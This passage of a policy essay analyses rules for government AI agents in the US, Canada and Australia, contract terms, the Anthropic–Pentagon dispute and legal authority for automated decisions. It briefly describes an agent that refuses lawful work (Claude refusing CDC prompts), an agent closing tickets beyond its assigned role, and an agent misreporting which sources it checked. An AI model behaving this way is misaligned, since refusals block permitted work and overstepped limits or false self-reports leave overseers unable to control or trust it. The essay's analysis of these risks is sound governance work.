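Ajay Phogat, an adviser to the chief information officer at Customs and Border Protection, defended human review at the same event. He compared AI to a gun in the hands of a child and said the adult who supplied it is "still responsible". That is a fair argument about blame, but it doesn't show that reviewers will notice mistakes or explain where an agency with fewer staff will find reviewers.

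Research on automation gives reason to doubt that reviewers will catch enough of an agent's errors. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people carry out a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid missed problems it failed to report, and followed its wrong advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. People without the aid did better at monitoring. A caseworker in a benefits office may have more time to review an agent's work, but could easily make the same two kinds of error, missing what the agent left out or accepting a figure that the file contradicts.

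Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people generally can't perform the oversight these policies expect of them, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty tools. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* similarly warns that human oversight can fail to protect people and may even leave them worse off.

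Human review can still be useful. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2026) advises that its effectiveness depends heavily on how an organization designs it, and recommends more formal and robust oversight where the risk is high. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for the British public sector, calls for review to be timely, meaningful and competent.

Whether an agency has enough staff for that review depends on which cases it checks. At 100,000 cases a year, the benefits agent handles about 400 per working day. Spending ten minutes on each would occupy more than eight full-time caseworkers, and Rojas could reasonably call that untenable. If the agent proposes 10,000 reductions a year and caseworkers check only those, they would review 40 a day, which is about one person's work. They should also sample the cases the agent leaves unchanged, or nobody will discover the people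 it underpays. An agency that can't assign one or two people to check cuts in support for the poor probably shouldn't automate those cuts.

### Impact or autonomy

Governments can base their rules for AI on the harm a wrong decision could do, or on how much the AI does on its own.

The case for basing rules on impact is that people care about harm, regardless of how independently the software caused it. Rules based only on autonomy would burden an agent that books meeting rooms by itself, though it is nearly harmless. They would not cover a model that scores disability claims, which can influence whether someone can pay the rent even if it takes no action itself.

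The argument for basing oversight on an agent's autonomy is that autonomy affects how fast errors spread and who can stop them. A flawed chatbot gives one bad draft to one employee, who may notice, while an agent with the same flaw can send a thousand letters overnight. Engineers can also use the level of autonomy to decide which safeguards to build, such as a limit on the number of actions per hour or a switch that stops the agent. M-25-21 requires few of these safeguards for an agent that isn't high-impact, even if it can delete files or email the public.

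The "principal basis" test makes a rule that is supposed to be about impact depend partly on autonomy. If the agency has a caseworker independently review the benefits agent's proposals, the agent may no longer count as high-impact, although a mistaken benefit cut would hurt the recipient just as much. A better rule would base what the agency owes the recipient, such as testing and appeals, on impact, and base the technical controls on autonomy. Canada comes fairly close, with a binding directive based on impact and separate advice on agents.

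### Canada's four levels of autonomy

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* illustrates four levels of autonomy with software that schedules meetings. The table adds equivalent examples for the benefits agent.

| Level | Scheduling a meeting | Checking benefits |
|---|---|---|
| 1, assistive | suggests times | points out an income mismatch |
| 2, semi-autonomous | drafts an invitation for approval | drafts a reduction for approval |
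| 3, high autonomy | schedules the meeting, then notifies the user | lowers the payment, then notifies a caseworker |
| 4, adaptive autonomy | watches for changes, reschedules within limits and passes on exceptions | watches wage data, adjusts payments within limits and passes on exceptions |

The benefits agent is at level 3. The levels themselves don't impose duties, but much of the advice depends on what an agent can do. Agents should start with read-only access where possible, and gain the power to act only for the step that needs it. A person should confirm any action that changes a system, unless its expected impact is demonstrably low and the action is trivially reversible. The department should also be able to stop the agent with a switch the agent can't control.

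In a fictional case from the guide, a service agent is supposed only to draft replies, but during a surge it starts closing people's tickets because some actions in the ticketing system close a ticket automatically. The department thinks it has a level 2 agent, but the connection to the ticketing system makes it a level 3 agent. An autonomy level is therefore reliable only if someone has tested the agent together with the systems it uses.

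The Canadian government also advises departments on reviewer fatigue. They should plan how much oversight an agent will need and how to pay for it. They should also watch for "automation drift", in which staff gradually start to treat suggestions as decisions. Occasionally, experts should do the agent's task by hand for comparison. M-25-21 requires periodic human review and training, but its requirements are less specific.

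### Canada's binding directive

Canada's binding rules apply to software that makes or assists administrative decisions, those that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* states that the rules apply even when an officer makes the final decision. They cover software that produces a score, summarizes a client's file, estimates the probability of fraud or recommends denying a benefit. They also cover software that makes one decision in a series leading to the final one.

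All three hard cases above would therefore be covered, and the department wouldn't have to work out whether its reviewers were paying attention. Pilots that affect real clients are also covered, as is simple automation that replaces human judgment. Software that only performs calculations or applies clear legal criteria, such as a minimum age, is exempt. The benefits agent's calculation of the new payment would be exempt on its own, but deciding whether two wage records concern the same person would not be.

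Because of this breadth, a department must complete an assessment even for a modest tool that summarizes files, which may discourage some useful tools. Canada limits the burden by varying the duties with the tool's impact level, which ranges from I to IV.

The department determines the impact level with a questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 75. If the safeguards earn at least 80% of their points, the department deducts 15% from the risk score. A final score of up to 25% of the maximum risk score is Level I, up to 50% is Level II, up to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

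The benefits agent uses personal data, affects people with low incomes and can cause harm that remains after an error is corrected, such as an eviction that back pay doesn't undo. It could plausibly score 95 points (56%), which is Level III. Strong safeguards would lower the score to about 81 points (48%), which is Level II.

Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. Level III also requires approval from the department's deputy head, its most senior official. If safeguards documented on paper lower a system from Level III to Level II, they could remove the human decision, which is defensible only if the safeguards work.

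The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of later amendments, kept the same division of levels. It added that departments should record when humans override a system and use those records to find and correct problems. Such records would help show whether a reviewer who approves nearly everything is actually reviewing.

### Australia's guidance on agents

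In June 2026 Australia published an addendum on agents to its technical standard for government AI. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026), which wrote the addendum, sees the most promise in using agents for high-volume, rule-based work. It wants authorized staff to be able to watch an agent in real time, intervene and stop it.

The addendum is best-practice guidance with eight new statements, on governance, memory, workflow design, data flows, choice of models, evaluation, tools and monitoring. The statement on workflow design, the most relevant here, calls for clear decision points and approvals so that one error doesn't set off a chain of others. The Digital Transformation Agency also suggests oversight arrangements such as a "human-on-the-loop" model, in which the agent runs by itself while people observe and step in when necessary.

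Observing an agent takes less work than approving each of its actions, but it may provide little oversight of the benefits agent. At 400 cases in an eight-hour day, a single observer would have 72 seconds per case. The observer might notice that benefit cuts had suddenly doubled, but would be unlikely to spot one person's wages in another person's record. The agency would also need a person to approve each cut before it takes effect.

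### The benefits agent in three countries

| Rule | Class of the benefits agent | Force | Can it cut a payment without a person's approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, M-25-21 | high-impact | binding on agencies | yes, with suitable oversight and a chance to appeal |
| Canada, directive | Level II or III | binding on most departments | yes at Level II, no at Level III |
| Canada, guide on agents | high autonomy | advice | no, a person should confirm the cut |
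| Australia, addendum | no separate class | best practice | possibly, if staff can watch and intervene |

The US places substantial duties on an agency once it accepts that an agent is high-impact. Canada's rules do more to protect people from purely automated decisions, at least at Level III, and require departments to publish their impact assessments. M-25-21 also requires an impact assessment, but agencies don't have to publish it, and the memo gives the public no enforceable rights. The controls in Australia's addendum suit agents well, but agencies have less incentive to adopt them.

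The schemes differ most if the agency makes the agent less autonomous. Suppose the agent now only drafts reductions and a caseworker decides. In Canada, the directive still applies because the agent assists the decision. In Australia, the caseworker's approval is the kind of decision point the addendum recommends. In the United States, the agency could declare that the agent's output is no longer a principal basis for the decision and drop all seven practices, including the testing that might have shown how often the drafts are wrong.

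## Limits written into contracts

Even if the agency declares that the benefits agent isn't high-impact, it can require testing in its contract with the vendor. A regulation covers every company in its scope, whether or not the company agrees, but a contract term binds only the vendor that signs it, and the two sides can negotiate over it. If the vendor breaks the term, the agency can withhold payment or end the contract.

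The vendor could promise in its contract to give 10 business days' notice before it changes the model. Under FedRAMP's rules, a vendor that switched models on April 5, 2027, could wait until April 19 to report it. The contract would require notice by March 22, so the agency could rerun its tests before the switch. If the vendor broke its promise, the agency would have a claim against it but would still have to recheck two weeks of decisions. The promise also wouldn't protect a disability office that bought the same agent under another contract.

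Two OMB memoranda require agencies to put such terms into their contracts, so the terms depend less on each agency's bargaining.

### Terms for buying AI

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), issued as memorandum M-25-22, sets out the general rules for AI contracts. It applies to contracts from solicitations issued since September 30, 2025, and to older contracts when an agency extends them. It does not cover the intelligence agencies or AI that is part of a national security system.

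Under M-25-22, the contract for the benefits agent has to do the following:

- let the agency test and monitor the agent regularly, for example every quarter
- make sure the agency can carry out the minimum practices for high-impact AI, if they apply
- permanently bar the vendor from training commercial AI on the agency's non-public data without its explicit consent
- protect people's privacy and keep down the cost of switching to another vendor

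The right to test is probably the most useful of these. It requires the vendor to give the agency the access and time to run its own evaluation, whereas FedRAMP's presumption makes it hard for the agency to demand the vendor's security test results. The agency must use test data that it has defined itself. The data should resemble real cases and stay hidden from the vendor, so that the vendor can't tune the agent to pass.

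M-25-22 is weaker on changes to the model. It encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before release, or that the vendor restore the old version if the new one fails. It also tells agencies to consider requiring notice before the vendor adds AI features. Both terms are optional, but they would do more than the mandatory ones to stop an untested model from deciding benefit cases. Restoring an old version requires the vendor to keep it available, and OpenAI's government interface offered only the latest model family.

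Some agents may be exempt from these terms. M-25-22 exempts common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor that corrects grammar. A product that people buy mainly for its AI is likely to be covered, but an agent added in an update to an ordinary office suite could be covered or exempt.

In a footnote, Vought describes high-impact AI as AI whose output is "the primary basis" for a decision, while M-25-21 uses "a principal basis". A contracting officer who read only the footnote might think the benefits agent doesn't qualify because a caseworker's judgment counts for more. M-25-21 should prevail because the footnote refers to it for the definition.

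### Terms for language models

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, turned it into instructions for buying language models. This memorandum, M-26-04, contains two "unbiased AI" principles:

- Truth-seeking: a model should answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is missing or contradictory.
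- Ideological neutrality: a model should be a nonpartisan tool. Developers should not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

An agency must request four things from anyone selling it a language model: the acceptable use policy; a "card" summarizing the model's training, risks and test scores; user guides; and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. It may also ask for more, such as the standing instructions given to the model, bias test results, or any changes made to comply with foreign regulations. Where practicable, it should avoid requiring vendors to hand over sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

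These requirements have applied to new solicitations since OMB issued the memorandum on December 11, 2025. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report violations. Agencies should also amend existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them. OMB exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them too.

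The contract should describe the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment. This wording supports termination for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation, so one slanted answer wouldn't normally end a contract. The memorandum expires on December 11, 2027, unless OMB extends it. Terms in a signed contract would presumably last until the contract ends or the parties change them.

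Hickok (2026) criticized M-26-04 for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The first criticism is fair, since the documents the memo requires at minimum all come from the seller's side. An agency could use its testing rights under M-25-22 to check some of the claims, but it would have to write political test questions as well as benefit cases.

### What an agent does and what a model says

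| Term | Source | Force on agencies | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular testing by the agency | M-25-22 | required | how badly the agent can act unnoticed |
| Performance standards for new versions | M-25-22 | encouraged | what a changed agent does |
| Notice of new AI features | M-25-22 | to consider | what a changed agent does |
| No training on agency data | M-25-22 | required | what the vendor does |
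| Two unbiased AI principles | M-26-04 | required | what the model says |
| Acceptable use policy | M-26-04 | must request | what the agency may use the model for |

The principles in M-26-04 suit a chatbot's answers better than an agent's actions. If a caseworker asks what a recipient earned in March and two wage records conflict, a truth-seeking model should point out the conflict. If an agent picks one record without mentioning the conflict and lowers the payment, a reviewer checking its output for honesty may find nothing wrong. The letter to the recipient could also describe the mistaken cut politely, neutrally and accurately.

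Truthfulness matters for agents because the agency relies on an agent's account of its own work. An agent that reports checking three sources when it checked one is more dangerous than one that says it checked only one. The truth-seeking principle concerns users' requests for facts or analysis, so an agency would need to add a contract term requiring agents to report their own work truthfully.

### GSA's proposed clause

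Each agency still writes its own contract terms under the two memoranda. GSA wants a standard clause, which would apply when the many agencies that use its price lists, the Multiple Award Schedule, buy through them.

GSA released the first draft of the clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on March 6. It would have applied to every Schedule contract for AI capabilities. According to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026), contractors would have had to disclose any AI they used in performing the contract, and GSA could have added the clause to existing contracts as well as new ones.

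The draft would also have removed most of the limits vendors set on how the government uses their AI. It would have given the government a license to use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose". Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) pointed out that the draft would also have overridden other contract terms on AI, including terms of service that the government had already accepted. If the benefits agent's vendor had prohibited using it to cut payments without human approval, the agency could have ignored that limit as long as such cuts were lawful.

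A uniform clause has advantages. A contracting officer at a small agency can't easily negotiate with a company the size of Google, and an agency shouldn't discover halfway through a project that the license forbids the project's purpose. The objections came largely from the contractors' side, with law firms warning of heavy new duties and a rushed process. GSA had used the comment procedure for updating its Schedule instead of ordinary rulemaking, according to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026). On March 13, Crowell & Moring told clients they had seven days left to comment. GSA later extended the period to April 3 and put off adding the clause to the Schedule, according to GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026).

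GSA published a revised version on June 17, "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems". It covers contracts in which a language model processes government data, so it would include the benefits agent. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes several concessions to contractors:

- GSA pulled back from the sweeping license for any lawful purpose.
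- A contractor gets written notice and a chance to fix a problem before the government ends the contract for cause.
- Contractors don't have to disclose trade secrets in their documentation.
- The clause caps what a contractor may owe for decommissioning a system.

The revised clause would still apply far down the supply chain. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explain in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that its duties pass to developers, operators, integrators and service providers who may never have signed the main contract. This would burden small resellers, which have little leverage over large developers, but it solves a problem for agencies, which gain little from a reseller's promise if only the developer can keep it.

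GSA published the revision in the Federal Register as a proposed rule. It was still a proposal at the end of June, and GSA doesn't appear to have finalized it since. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) lists the revision's subjects as data protection, intellectual property and ethical development. An AI agent handling benefits might well comply with the revised clause if it kept income data safe but lowered the wrong person's payment.

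Hayes, Shirley and Timm (2026) placed the March draft in the aftermath of the government's "very public breakup" with Anthropic, the maker of the language model Claude. The timing fits, but the draft is dated February and the breakup became official only on February 27, so GSA may already have been working on it.

### Two restrictions on Claude

US intelligence and defense agencies had been using Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of what went wrong. In it, Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. The Defense Department had cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

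Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but it had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

In the fall of 2025, the Defense Department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, where Pentagon staff later built 103,000 agents. The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two restrictions. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include an "any lawful use" term in all its contracts for AI services.

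Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it did not, he would designate the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused publicly on February 26.

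The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. Hegseth announced the designation and barred the military's contractors from any commercial activity with the company. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform the same day, and the personnel office blocked access to Claude. But contract talks continued, and on March 4 Emil Michael, the under secretary handling them, wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here."

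### The department's case

The department's central argument is that elected leaders and military commanders should decide how to use force within the law, and that a supplier that prohibits some lawful uses takes part of that decision for itself. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government and refuse its business, but objects to a mission-critical vendor keeping control over lawful military uses.

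The department also denied wanting to do what Anthropic feared. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). On this view, the law already set the needed limit, and writing it into the contract would only add disputes about its meaning.

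As an example of how a restriction might work in practice, Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception. Anthropic presumably meant to show flexibility, but officers planning for an attack understandably found the idea alarming. Michael also argued that the military can't fully inspect a language model and so has to trust its maker, and that Anthropic's conduct during the talks had destroyed that trust.

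### Anthropic's case

Anthropic based its restrictions on what it knew about Claude. Amodei told the department that the model was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

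The company said it had never objected to a particular military operation. It accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the department to another supplier if it preferred one.

Anthropic's legal complaint alleged that the government had retaliated against it for protected speech. A customer who dislikes a seller's terms can buy elsewhere, but the government also tried to cut Anthropic off from other agencies and military contractors, right after the company publicly criticized the government's position.

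The department had good reason to want a supplier without such restrictions, and Anthropic had good reason not to sell a use it considered unsafe. These positions conflict less than the public statements suggest, because an ordinary end to the contract would have respected both.

### Two courts and two laws

The department made its designation under two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined to suspend the designation under the other law. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military technology during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

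Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in a final decision on August 27. Section 3252 of the military code, the law at issue, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The department's memorandum had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, but the department's lawyers had since backed away from the claim of backdoor access. They also conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin held that the measures were unlawful retaliation for speech and that Anthropic had been denied a hearing beforehand. She noted that the department could still choose another vendor.

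The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), upholding the exclusion of Claude under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the 2–1 majority, which cited the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused contract terms, not because of its speech. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the department's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

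| Measure | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Order to all agencies to stop using Anthropic's products | blocked by Lin |
| Ban on military contractors' business with Anthropic | blocked by Lin |
| Designation under section 3252 | struck down by Lin |
| Designation under the 2018 act | upheld; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of bad motive. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, contends that the majority relied on a dictionary where Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. The request was still pending on November 20, when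 Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings for the executive. They show that it is willing to do this, but three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

In an ordinary negotiation, an AI vendor that insists on a usage limit risks losing the sale. If the September ruling stands, a vendor to the military also risks being formally excluded as a security threat, and many vendors will conclude that it is safer not to ask for limits.

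### What a vendor can enforce

A vendor can limit a model by training it to refuse certain requests, running software to detect misuse, and making customers agree to a usage policy. Anthropic does all three with its commercial product. In the government version, the monitoring software can't intervene. It only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see.

The two restrictions in dispute were only promises by the customer. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated as undisputed that Anthropic could not enforce them technically, read the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivery. If an officer had used Claude for a prohibited purpose, Anthropic might never have found out. This makes the department's fear that Anthropic could veto an operation in progress less plausible. The restrictions also offered less protection than the public argument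 implied, although government lawyers do read contracts and a clear prohibition gives a reluctant employee something to cite.

Trained refusals work even when the vendor can't see how its model is being used. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and nothing in the court record suggests bad intent. Still, the episode gives some support to the D.C. Circuit's concern, because it shows that a model can obstruct lawful work without anyone tampering with it. An agent could refuse in the same way halfway through a task. Testing before deployment would help, and the department already tests each new version of Claude. Deleting the usage policy from the contract would not help, because the refusals are trained into the model.

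A vendor of the benefits agent faces a similar problem. Its policy might require a caseworker to approve every benefit cut, but the agency could bypass that step by connecting the agent directly to the payment system. The vendor might notice if it runs the service and can examine the agent's tool calls. However, under M-25-22, agencies are to let vendors collect and keep agency data only when reasonably necessary for the contract's purposes. These privacy limits also make it harder for the vendor to check how the agency treats recipients.

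### Vendor, agency or Congress

| Who sets the limit | What they can see | How they can enforce it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | its own tests, and often little of the actual use | train the model to refuse, or decline to sell | the agency can switch to another vendor |
| Agency | accounts, logs and individual cases | remove a permission or stop the agent | it polices itself and wants the work done |
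| Congress | reports, audits and testimony | pass laws that bind every agency and vendor | slow, and far from any single case |

Vendors know the most about how their models fail, which is a good reason to listen to them but a weaker reason to let them decide what the government may do. Voters can't remove a vendor's chief executive, and a company with worse judgment than Anthropic's could use the same power to block something valuable. A vendor's limit also stops applying when the agency changes vendors. Hegseth said the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns, and by September its staff could use ChatGPT and Grok for sensitive work.

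Of the three, only the agency can watch an AI agent at work and stop it within minutes, so the agency should set the permissions and do the testing. But an "all lawful uses" term also lets the agency decide how far to go when the law is unclear, and an agency under pressure to save money or win a war is a poor judge of how far it should go.

That leaves Congress to decide which uses to forbid. Legislation is in principle the best place for such limits, because the same rule would bind every department, whichever company supplies the model. If legality is the only limit, as the department holds, the law has to be good enough. Amodei's worry about an agent that collects too much by accident remains, even though Parnell was right that mass surveillance is illegal. A law could address it by limiting what an agent may search and keep, and by requiring the agency to log both for auditors.

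Congress may take years to write such a law, and AI models change every few months. Until then, a vendor's refusal to sell a model for uses where it is unreliable may be the only limit available, so it would be unwise to punish vendors for refusing. A reasonable compromise is for vendors to disclose their restrictions and known failures before the sale, and for agencies to decline to buy if they can't accept them. M-26-04 already requires civilian agencies to request the acceptable use policy, but not evidence of how often an agent built on the model takes the wrong action, which the benefits agency would need more.

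## Acts that only an authorized official may perform

Some government acts are valid only if an official with the right authority performs them, however well software could do the same work. A contract can require the vendor to test the benefits agent, but it can't give the agent the legal power to cut a payment.

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, under the principal's control. A lawyer who accepts a settlement for a client is an agent, and the client has to honor the settlement. An AI agent is not an agent in this sense, because it can't legally agree to the role and nobody can sue it for doing the job badly. American law generally treats a program as a tool of whoever uses it.

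A tool can still produce legal effects. When a shop's website accepts an order, the shop has usually made a contract, because it set up the site to accept orders. The federal government is much harder to bind than a private company, which can also be bound by apparent authority. If a company lets an employee act as its buyer, a seller who reasonably believes the employee has that role can often hold the company to the deal.

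### The farmer who relied on the wrong advice

In the Supreme Court's *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), a wheat grower applied for insurance from a government-owned company and told its local agent that most of the crop was being reseeded on winter wheat acreage. The local office said the crop was insurable. The grower didn't know that a published regulation excluded such wheat. Drought then destroyed the crop, and the company refused to pay.

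The Supreme Court sided with the company, holding that anyone who deals with the government "takes the risk of having accurately ascertained" that its representative is acting within their authority. The official needs actual authority, meaning power that a law, a regulation or a superior has granted. In *United States v. Zenith-Godley Company* (1961), a federal appeals court relied on this decision, and companies had to return money that a government corporation had paid them without authority for butter.

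If the benefits agent wrongly tells a recipient by email that extra shifts won't affect the payment, the recipient will probably have to repay the difference, unless the program forgives overpayments that weren't the recipient's fault. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the Supreme Court refused disability benefits to a man who had lost them by following outdated advice from a Navy office. This result is harsh even when a person gives the advice, and it is worse with an agent because the agent can send the same mistake to thousands of people who have no way to look up what it is authorized to promise.

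These cases limit what the government owes when someone makes an unauthorized promise, but they don't let an agency deny responsibility for a harmful act on the grounds that software performed it.

### Work reserved for government employees

Federal policy calls a function inherently governmental if it is so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform it. In 2011, the Office of Federal Procurement Policy (OFPP), the part of OMB that sets contracting policy, explained in Policy Letter 11-01 how to apply this definition.

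Work qualifies by its nature if it uses sovereign power, such as commanding troops. It also qualifies if someone has to choose between courses of action and commit the government to one. A contractor may still make such a choice if existing rules confine it to an acceptable range and officials approve or regularly oversee the results. Contractors may also gather facts and give advice, but the letter warns against letting their work come so close to a finished decision that the official has little left to decide.

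The benefits agent would not be performing an inherently governmental function if it calculated a payment from a formula. It would come closer if it decided which of two conflicting wage records to believe, because someone's income depends on that decision and the rules may not settle it.

The Trump administration has been rewriting the acquisition rules since 2025, but the rules on inherently governmental functions have survived so far. When GSA (2025) adopted the new Part 7, it listed Policy Letter 11-01 among the requirements it was keeping. The model text published by the Department of Energy (2025) still has a subpart on these functions. The new definitions followed a separate schedule, and the Department of Commerce (2025) adopted them effective January 15, 2026.

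Agencies have been using the new text through "deviations", permissions to depart from the official rulebook. The government began the formal process of changing the rulebook on June 23, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). The proposals cover 20 parts and give no date for final rules. The Federal Register notice for Part 7 (2026) mentions dropping a clause on the "right of first refusal", which gives federal workers displaced by a contract first claim on the contractor's job openings.

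### Contractor, tool or neither

According to the contracting website SamSearch, the subpart applies to all contracts for services. It was written for a choice between employees and contractors, and software that an agency runs itself isn't obviously either.

One could treat the agent as a contractor. If a company's staff decided benefit cases for the agency, the rule would apply, and the agency shouldn't be able to avoid it by having the company's software make the same decisions. This argument is strong when the vendor runs the agent and delivers finished decisions. It is weaker when the agency runs the agent on its own machines, because no outside company performs the service. The agency also cannot sue the software or bar it from future contracts, as it could a contractor.

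The more common view is that the agent is a tool, so an employee who uses one still decides the case, just as an employee who uses a calculator still does the calculation. This view keeps responsibility with a person and doesn't require a new legal category, but it assumes that an employee is using the tool. If the agent settles 400 cases a day and nobody looks at them, it is hard to say which employee decided any of them.

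The agent could also be neither. The definition requires federal employees to perform inherently governmental work, and software isn't an employee. Read literally, it bars an agent from ever completing such work alone, whoever owns the agent. That would close the gap in the tool argument, but the policy was written to control outsourcing, not to restrict an agency's own computers. The literal reading might not forbid much routine automation, though, since a program that only applies a fixed formula exercises no discretion.

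A court would probably treat an AI agent as a tool. That settles who is responsible, but it doesn't establish that the responsible official made a decision.

### Committing money

Normally, only a contracting officer can sign a federal contract. The officer holds a certificate called a warrant, which states any limits on their authority, such as a maximum contract value. Other employees can receive written authority to make small purchases, usually with a government charge card. When appointing people to these roles, agencies have traditionally had to consider each candidate's judgment, character and reputation.

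The Antideficiency Act bars federal officers and employees from spending or promising more than Congress has provided, or committing money before Congress provides it, unless another law allows it. Violators can be suspended or dismissed, and a knowing and willful violation is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. The agency must report every violation to the President and Congress.

An agent could raise an Antideficiency Act question by accepting the terms of an online address service that require the customer to cover all the company's legal losses, without limit. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in 2012 that an employee with contracting authority violates the Act by accepting such terms, while an employee without that authority doesn't, because the click doesn't bind the government. By the same reasoning, an agent's click shouldn't bind the government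 either. A standard clause in federal contracts also makes such promises to cover losses unenforceable.

The case is harder if a contracting officer connects an agent to the ordering system and gives it a budget. Reordering printer paper at a price the officer has already agreed to is much like the shop's website accepting an order. But if the agent chooses the supplier and the terms, it is making the judgment that the warrant entrusts to the officer. A seller can't tell which of these happened, and under *Merrill* the seller bears the risk that the purchase was unauthorized. An official with enough authority may approve an unauthorized purchase afterwards, but only if the money was available at the time and other conditions are met.

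Several agents can also overspend together. If ten agents each check an account that holds $40,000 and then order $10,000 of services, every order looks affordable, but the total is $100,000. Ordinary accounting software can prevent this by setting the money aside before each order goes out.

### Making a binding decision

Congress usually gives a power to a named official or agency, and the holder often wants to pass it to someone else. *U.S. Telecom Ass'n v. FCC* is the leading case on when this is allowed. The Federal Communications Commission had let state regulators decide which parts of the established telephone companies' networks had to be leased to competitors. The D.C. Circuit struck this down in an opinion by Judge Stephen Williams (2004).

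Under that decision, an agency is presumed to be allowed to delegate to its own subordinates unless Congress indicated otherwise. It may delegate to outsiders only if Congress authorized it, because outsiders blur the lines of accountability and may have goals of their own. Outsiders can collect facts and offer advice, but the agency has to make the decision and can't simply rubber-stamp theirs. Stephenson (2023), in *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves*, recalls that the earlier case law looked like "a confusing mess" to a new law clerk, and credits Williams with putting it in order.

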